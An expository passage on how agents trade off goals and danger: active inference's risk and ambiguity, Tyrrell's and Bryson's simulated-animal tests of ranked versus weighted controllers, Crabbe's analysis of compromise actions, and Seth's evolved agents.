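Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. An agent that keeps ambiguity low goes to places where it can see clearly. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. They also show that minimizing expected free energy favors both observations the agent prefers and observations it learns a lot from, so the theory doesn't need a separate bonus for exploring.

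"Risk" here measures how far the agent's predicted probabilities for outcomes differ from its preferred ones, not how dangerous an action is. Suppose the survey robot's designers write its preference as a 99.9% chance of surviving each trip. Considering survival alone, the risk is 0.148 for Crossing, 0.014 for Edge and zero for Detour, which matches the preference exactly. Stay has a risk of 0.001, slightly worse than Detour, because certain survival also differs from the preference. If the designers had written 95%, Crossing would have had no risk. If they had written 100%, every route with any danger would have had infinite risk and, as with the infinite penalty, the robot couldn't have distinguished Detour from Crossing.

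The theory therefore still needs an exchange rate between information and danger. The rate is implicit in the preferred probabilities, where designers may find it harder to judge than if it were given as a number of map cells. Da Costa and colleagues recommend active inference for uses such as robot-assisted surgery because it avoids outcomes the agent disfavours and makes the agent's goals explicit. But how strongly it avoids those outcomes also depends on the preferred probabilities.

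Da Costa and colleagues also say that, in theory, active inference can restate any learning program that fits its assumptions. Sceptics can object that if the theory can describe a reckless robot and a timid one equally well, given suitable preferences, then its fit to an animal's behaviour is weak evidence that the animal's brain works that way. For the same reason, a designer couldn't use the theory to decide which of the two robots to build.

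## Ranked and weighted controllers compared in the same simulated world

A more direct way to choose between designs is to test them on the same task. In 1993, Tyrrell tested several controllers in turn in the same simulated animal and counted how often it mated before it died. In 2000, Bryson ran a ranked controller through the same tests.

### The animal and its world

The animal lives on a grid of 25 by 25 squares for at most 5,000 steps, or ten simulated days. It needs water and three nutrients, and it has to clean itself and avoid getting too hot or cold. Predators hunt it on the ground and from the air. By day it can see up to three squares away, though it sometimes misses things or sees things that aren't there. At night it sees nothing outside its own square, so it needs to be in its den.

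The agent's health starts at 1, and the agent dies if it falls to 0. A shortage of food or water lowers its health gradually, while accidents can kill it at once. Stepping onto a dangerous square, such as a cliff, is fatal at least 15% of the time.

By exploring, the animal learns where to find food and water, but it can also get lost. Each move adds a small random error to its estimate of its position. After 100 moves without passing a place it recognises, the estimate is typically off by about two squares in each direction, which is most of the distance it can see. If it can't find its den by nightfall, it spends the night among predators, unable to see.

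To mate, the animal must first find a receptive female and court her. About half the females are not receptive and will attack if it tries to mate with them. The animal is scored only on how many times it mates, so its other goals, including staying alive, matter only as far as they help it mate. In the same way, all the goals of a robot built only to make maps serve mapmaking.

Chance made some lives far more successful than others. For one controller, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was as large as the average score. Tyrrell therefore ran each controller about 6,600 times, split equally between the standard world and three variants. The variants changed how well the animal could see, how accurately it could navigate, and how its movements affected its energy use and visibility to predators.

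### Tyrrell's results

| Controller | How it chooses | Average matings per life |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton network | Every goal contributes to the score of every relevant action | 8.31 |
| Drives | The strongest drive selects a goal, then the best action for it | 6.23 |
| Decision hierarchy | Selects a goal, then a narrower task, then an action | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | Like drives, but unmet needs build up over time | 2.71 |
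| Maes | Actions activate one another until one is strong enough | 0.25 |

The drives controller is partly a ranking. A clearly visible, close predator produced a drive of 0.99, and a neighbouring cliff produced 0.98. Thirst could never exceed 0.95 and mating could never exceed 0.92, so escaping from such a predator always came before both. Thirst and mating competed with each other according to need and opportunity.

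Lorenz's controller chose actions in the same way once it had selected a goal, but it scored less than half as much. In the first version, the urge to mate kept building until it outweighed even escaping from predators. Tyrrell capped such urges and stopped them from growing overnight, but they still didn't match the animal's actual needs. One strength was that the animal carried out sequences of actions more single-mindedly than with any other controller.

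The network designed by the computer scientist Pattie Maes did worst. In this network, thirst activates "drink", and if there is no water on the square, "drink" activates "approach water". The two then reinforce each other. An animal that was about equally hungry and thirsty therefore often left food it was standing on and walked towards water. Tyrrell calculated for a simple case that the preparatory action would overtake the immediately useful one within five rounds of activation, whatever the network's settings.

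The extended Rosenblatt and Payton network, which combines the goals' recommendations before choosing an action, also failed at first. Almost every goal recommended some movement, so the animal kept moving and never ate, drank or mated. Tyrrell then added heavy penalties for actions whose benefits were delayed or uncertain, but these stopped even a very hungry animal from approaching visible food. The version that scored 8.31 had milder penalties and a different formula for combining recommendations.

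Tyrrell attributed its success largely to compromise actions, which the drives controller and the decision hierarchy rule out by picking a goal first. The decision hierarchy also divides goals into narrower tasks but scored no better than the drives controller, which supports this explanation.

However, the size of the advantage depended heavily on the world. The network averaged 13.38 matings to 8.78 for drives when movement was changed, and 3.61 to 3.29 when sight was changed. More than half of the network's overall lead over drives came from the movement variant.

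### A ranked animal

In *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* (2000), Bryson questioned whether an agent needs to consider all its goals at every step. Bryson's controller uses selective attention. It concentrates on one goal and ignores most information about the others, but keeps checking for more urgent goals.

The first version had only one goal, mating. On average the animal lived for less than half a day, but it mated slightly more than twice, which was already far better than with Maes's network. Bryson then added other goals one at a time, testing each addition and its place in the order over about 800 lives. The result was roughly this list:

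1. If a predator is near, freeze under cover, run away or keep watching it.
2. If a mate is near, pursue it, court it and mate.
3. If it is late, head for the den.
4. Look around for predators.
5. During the day, use any needed resource that is available, or move on.
6. At night, sleep in the den.

After rule 3 or 4 had acted, it paused for at least five cycles so that the rules below it could have a turn.

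This animal scored about 65% as much as Tyrrell's network. Bryson watched it step by step to find out why, and repaired each fault:

- Cats often killed the animal while it was freezing. Bryson stopped it from freezing when a cat was near.
- It stayed close to shelter and hardly explored except when chasing mates. Bryson reduced the influence of shelter on its choice of direction.
- It then explored so far that it got lost and couldn't find its den at nightfall. Bryson added a rule, just above rule 3, that sent it towards home when it was getting lost.
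- It ran into cliffs and harmless-looking but dangerous animals while chasing mates. Bryson made it take these into account when choosing a direction.

The second repair caused the third problem. The animal had been too cautious to explore, so its weakness in navigation appeared only when it began to do so. A designer who tested each rule separately would probably have missed this.

The last repair also made the controller less purely ranked. Mating still came before finding food, but the animal no longer ran straight towards a mate if a cliff was in the way. It could pursue one goal while taking account of another, as Tyrrell had wanted compromise actions to do.

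### Tuning the thresholds

Some faults were harder to fix. The animal often "saw" predators that weren't there. If it reacted to every faint sign, it kept interrupting its pursuit of mates, but if it waited until it was sure, it died sooner. The best threshold for reacting depended on how much mating time a false alarm used up and how often a missed predator would be fatal. A ranking that puts escape first doesn't specify how strong the evidence of a predator must be before the animal flees.

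Bryson tuned six thresholds. Four determined when to watch or flee from each kind of predator, one when to seek shelter, and one when to avoid dangerous places. Linear regression couldn't find good values, because the thresholds' effects were nonlinear and depended on one another. Bryson instead tried random combinations in 4,400 trials, then tested each of the few best over another 800 lives, because a bad combination could do well once by luck. The best combination raised the average score by 25%.

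The tuned animal beat Tyrrell's network in every world except the one with changed movement. Bryson suspected that the animal was spending too much time feeding or making itself too visible there, so in the final version Bryson split rule 5 into separate rules. This removed a part of the controller that had looked for compromises between resources. Bryson also made the animal flee the way it explored, but faster.

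### The ranked animal against the weighted network

These are the final scores, in matings per life. The last two columns come from worlds with much less food. For example, the standard world starts with 50 to 81 sources of fruit, and the scarce version with 5 to 35.

| World | Ranked | Weighted | Ranked, scarce food | Weighted, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | **9.12** | 8.09 | **8.17** | 4.77 |
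| Changed sight | **4.02** | 3.61 | **3.56** | 2.46 |
| Changed navigation | **9.67** | 8.16 | **10.79** | 4.56 |
| Changed movement | 11.23 | **13.38** | 10.74 | **12.53** |

The difference between the two controllers is statistically significant in each individual comparison. With normal food, though, the ranked animal does better in three worlds and worse in one, and these differences nearly cancel out. It averages 8.5 matings over the four worlds and the network averages 8.3, a difference that Bryson reports as not statistically significant.

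When food was scarce, the ranked animal did clearly better, averaging 8.3 matings to the network's 6.1. In the standard world, scarcity lowered the ranked animal's score by about 10% and the network's by 41%.

This is some evidence against the view that weighted controllers adapt better to new situations. A plausible explanation is that the network's weights were right only for plentiful food. When food is scarce, a patch in sight is worth more because the next one may be far away, but a fixed weight doesn't change to reflect this. The network still performed well with changed movement, where running and mating used less energy and so food mattered less. That fits the explanation, but neither Tyrrell nor Bryson tested it by retuning the network for scarce food.

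With changed navigation, the ranked animal oddly mated more often when food was scarce. It may have been wasting time on feeding when food was plentiful, as Bryson had suspected in another simulated world. If so, even the winning controller was some way from the best possible trade-off.

Bryson also argued that the ranked controller was much simpler to design. It had 26 thresholds, while the network had 264 weights. Most of these numbers needed little thought, because 20 of the thresholds took one of four standard values and 189 of the weights were either 1 or −1, leaving 6 unusual thresholds and 75 unusual weights. But these counts leave out the order of the rules and their conditions, which took up much of Bryson's development time. Programming took about six days, spread over three weeks because each change needed so many test runs.

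### How far to trust the scores

When an animal did something obviously wrong, such as leaving food to look for water when equally hungry and thirsty, Tyrrell could trace the fault to the controller's design and show why it would also occur elsewhere. Tyrrell considered differences in average score much weaker evidence, because they depended on one simulator and on how well somebody had adjusted each controller.

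Tyrrell tried to be fair by spending about the same time tuning each controller. But people rarely tune different designs equally well in the same time, and an attempt to tune them with genetic algorithms (programs that improve settings by random variation and selection) failed. Tyrrell had also extended the winning network and wanted to show that it was a good design.

Bryson likewise designed the winning controller in the later test, and acknowledges the advantage of having a score to beat. Tuning six thresholds improved the ranked animal by 25%, more than its final lead of 13% in the standard world. A similar search through the network's 75 weights might have reversed the result, although it would have been much harder.

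The differences within each family are also larger than the difference between Bryson's controller and Tyrrell's network. The animal controlled by Tyrrell's network at first never mated, but the network later achieved the highest score of the five. Drives scored more than twice as high as Lorenz's controller, even though both select one goal at a time. A designer who knows only whether a controller is ranked or weighted therefore knows little about how well it will work.

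The tests are least informative about situations the designers did not foresee. Both designers could watch the simulated animal die, change the controller and start again, but an agent with only one life can't be corrected after it dies. The scarce-food worlds come closest to testing an unforeseen situation, but Bryson chose them, and a world can change in many ways besides food becoming scarce.

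The scores also don't carry over easily to other bodies and senses. The animal can see only three squares, so its information about distant goals is often missing or wrong, and ignoring those goals may do less harm as a result. O'Bryne, who tested a controller in a predator-and-prey task with robots, points out that researchers still lack systematic ways to analyse how such controllers perform with different physical and perceptual abilities.

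### How much compromise actions gain

Bryson's result raised doubts about how much compromise actions matter. In *On Compromise Strategies for Action Selection with Proscriptive Goals*, Frederick Crabbe examined such actions in a world simple enough that he could calculate a close approximation to the best policy. The paper appears in the workshop volume *Modeling Natural Action Selection*, edited by Bryson, Prescott and Seth (2005).

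An agent tries to reach a target, such as a mate, while avoiding a predator. Reaching the target is worth 100 points, and an attack takes away 100. At every step, the target may disappear, the predator may leave, or the predator may attack, with a probability that depends on how close the agent is. In most versions, the predator can attack only within 20 units. The agent moves one unit per step in any direction.

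Crabbe compared the best policy with three simple rules:

- *Direct* heads straight for the target and ignores the predator.
- *Max goal* heads for the target when outside the danger zone and directly away from the predator when inside it.
- *Skirt* heads for the target unless the next step would enter the danger zone, in which case it follows the edge.

Direct did less than half as well as the others. Max goal served only one goal at a time, so it zigzagged in and out of the danger zone, and the best policy scored 29.6% more than it did. The best policy beat skirt by only 0.1%, and by only 0.2% even when the danger faded gradually with distance instead of stopping at an edge.

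Skirt is close to a threshold rule that treats every step outside the danger zone as equally safe. A ranked controller can therefore get nearly all the benefit of compromise in this world if its threshold is set correctly. Crabbe's agent had the exact threshold, whereas Bryson had to search for good thresholds by trial and error.

The gain is small partly because skirt follows almost the same path as the best policy. The best policy steers the agent around the danger zone from the start, while skirt takes it up to the edge before turning. Suppose the predator is directly between the agent and the target, 40 units from each. The shortest safe path is about 90 steps and skirt's is about 97. If the target has a 0.5% chance of disappearing at each step, the agent reaches it 64% of the time by the shortest path and 62% of the time with skirt. From most other starting points, the two paths differ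 less.

Inside the danger zone, the best policy is usually to run directly away from the predator and pursue the target later, rather than compromise between the two goals. This may not hold if the predator is likely to leave soon or unlikely to attack.

Crabbe had earlier studied agents with two desirable targets, either of which might disappear. The best policy, which could head between them, did only slightly better than the best rule that picked one target and went straight to it. The other known methods of compromising did worse than choosing the target with the higher expected utility.

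Crabbe suggests that researchers have been using "compromise" for both a single step in a direction between two goals and the choice of a destination that serves both. Such a step differs little from a step straight towards one goal, but the choice of destination can make a much larger difference. Suppose one site offers 10 units of food, another offers 10 of water, and a third offers 6 of each. Visiting the first two uses 12 units of energy in travel, leaving 8 of the 20 collected, while visiting the third uses only 3, leaving 9 of 12. The agent should choose the third site and walk straight there, although it is not the best place for either food or water.

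Under this hypothesis, which Crabbe had not yet tested, an agent should consider several goals when it decides where to go, but can often ignore most of them on the way. Bryson's animal did nearly the reverse. It selected one goal at a time from its list and compromised mainly in the direction it took. Without those compromises it ran into cliffs, so they mattered more than one might expect from Crabbe's 0.1%. That figure is the extra gain over a rule that already avoids the danger zone. An agent that ignores danger, as Crabbe's direct rule does, performs far worse.

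Animals don't always compromise between threats either. *Behavioural and neural responses of crabs show evidence for selective attention* describes fiddler crabs that faced two simulated predators at once. Most ran directly away from one, even when this meant running straight towards the other. Crabbe also doubts that some apparent compromises in animals are real. A cricket that walks between two calling mates may be hearing their calls as one sound from somewhere in the middle.

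### Agents that evolve their own trade-offs

Tyrrell's and Bryson's controllers contain goals and actions that a designer defined. Seth's *The Ecology of Action Selection* describes agents with no explicit goals or actions. Each agent has two wheels and lives among two kinds of food and nine traps. It has one battery for each kind of food, and both run down steadily. The agent dies if both are empty or if it touches a trap.

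Pairs of sensors measure the distance to the nearest food of each kind and to the nearest trap. Nine links on each side turn these readings into commands for the wheels. Each link has a curve that sets how strongly the wheel responds at each distance, and the level of one battery can shift or tilt the curve. The agent never compares a list of actions. It adds up the commands for each wheel, and the difference in speed between the wheels steers it toward food or away from a trap.

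A genetic algorithm set the shapes of the curves. It started with 100 random agents, favoured the more successful ones as parents, and slightly altered their offspring. An agent ran for up to 800 steps, and at each step it earned points equal to its average battery level as a fraction of a full charge. Successful agents regularly appeared after about 200 generations.

The score contains no penalty for touching a trap. An agent that dies at step 100 just loses what it would have scored in the remaining 700 steps. How strongly agents evolve to avoid traps therefore depends on how much future score they would lose by dying. The survey robot's designers also calculated the weight on danger from the value of the future the robot would lose.

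The earlier paper *Evolving action selection and selective attention without action, attention, or selection* reports that such links can produce the full range of behaviour that researchers usually attribute to action selection. This shows that an agent can trade off food against danger without a ranking or an explicit comparison of utilities. The evolved agents lived in a much simpler world than Tyrrell's animal, so the result doesn't show that they would beat either kind of controller.

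Seth's method also relies on a large supply of expendable agents. Two hundred generations produce about 20,000 new agents, and any number of them can die in traps while the algorithm finds better curves. If the traps later became harder to detect, the agents could respond only as their existing curves and battery levels allowed. Any further improvement would require another round of evolution.
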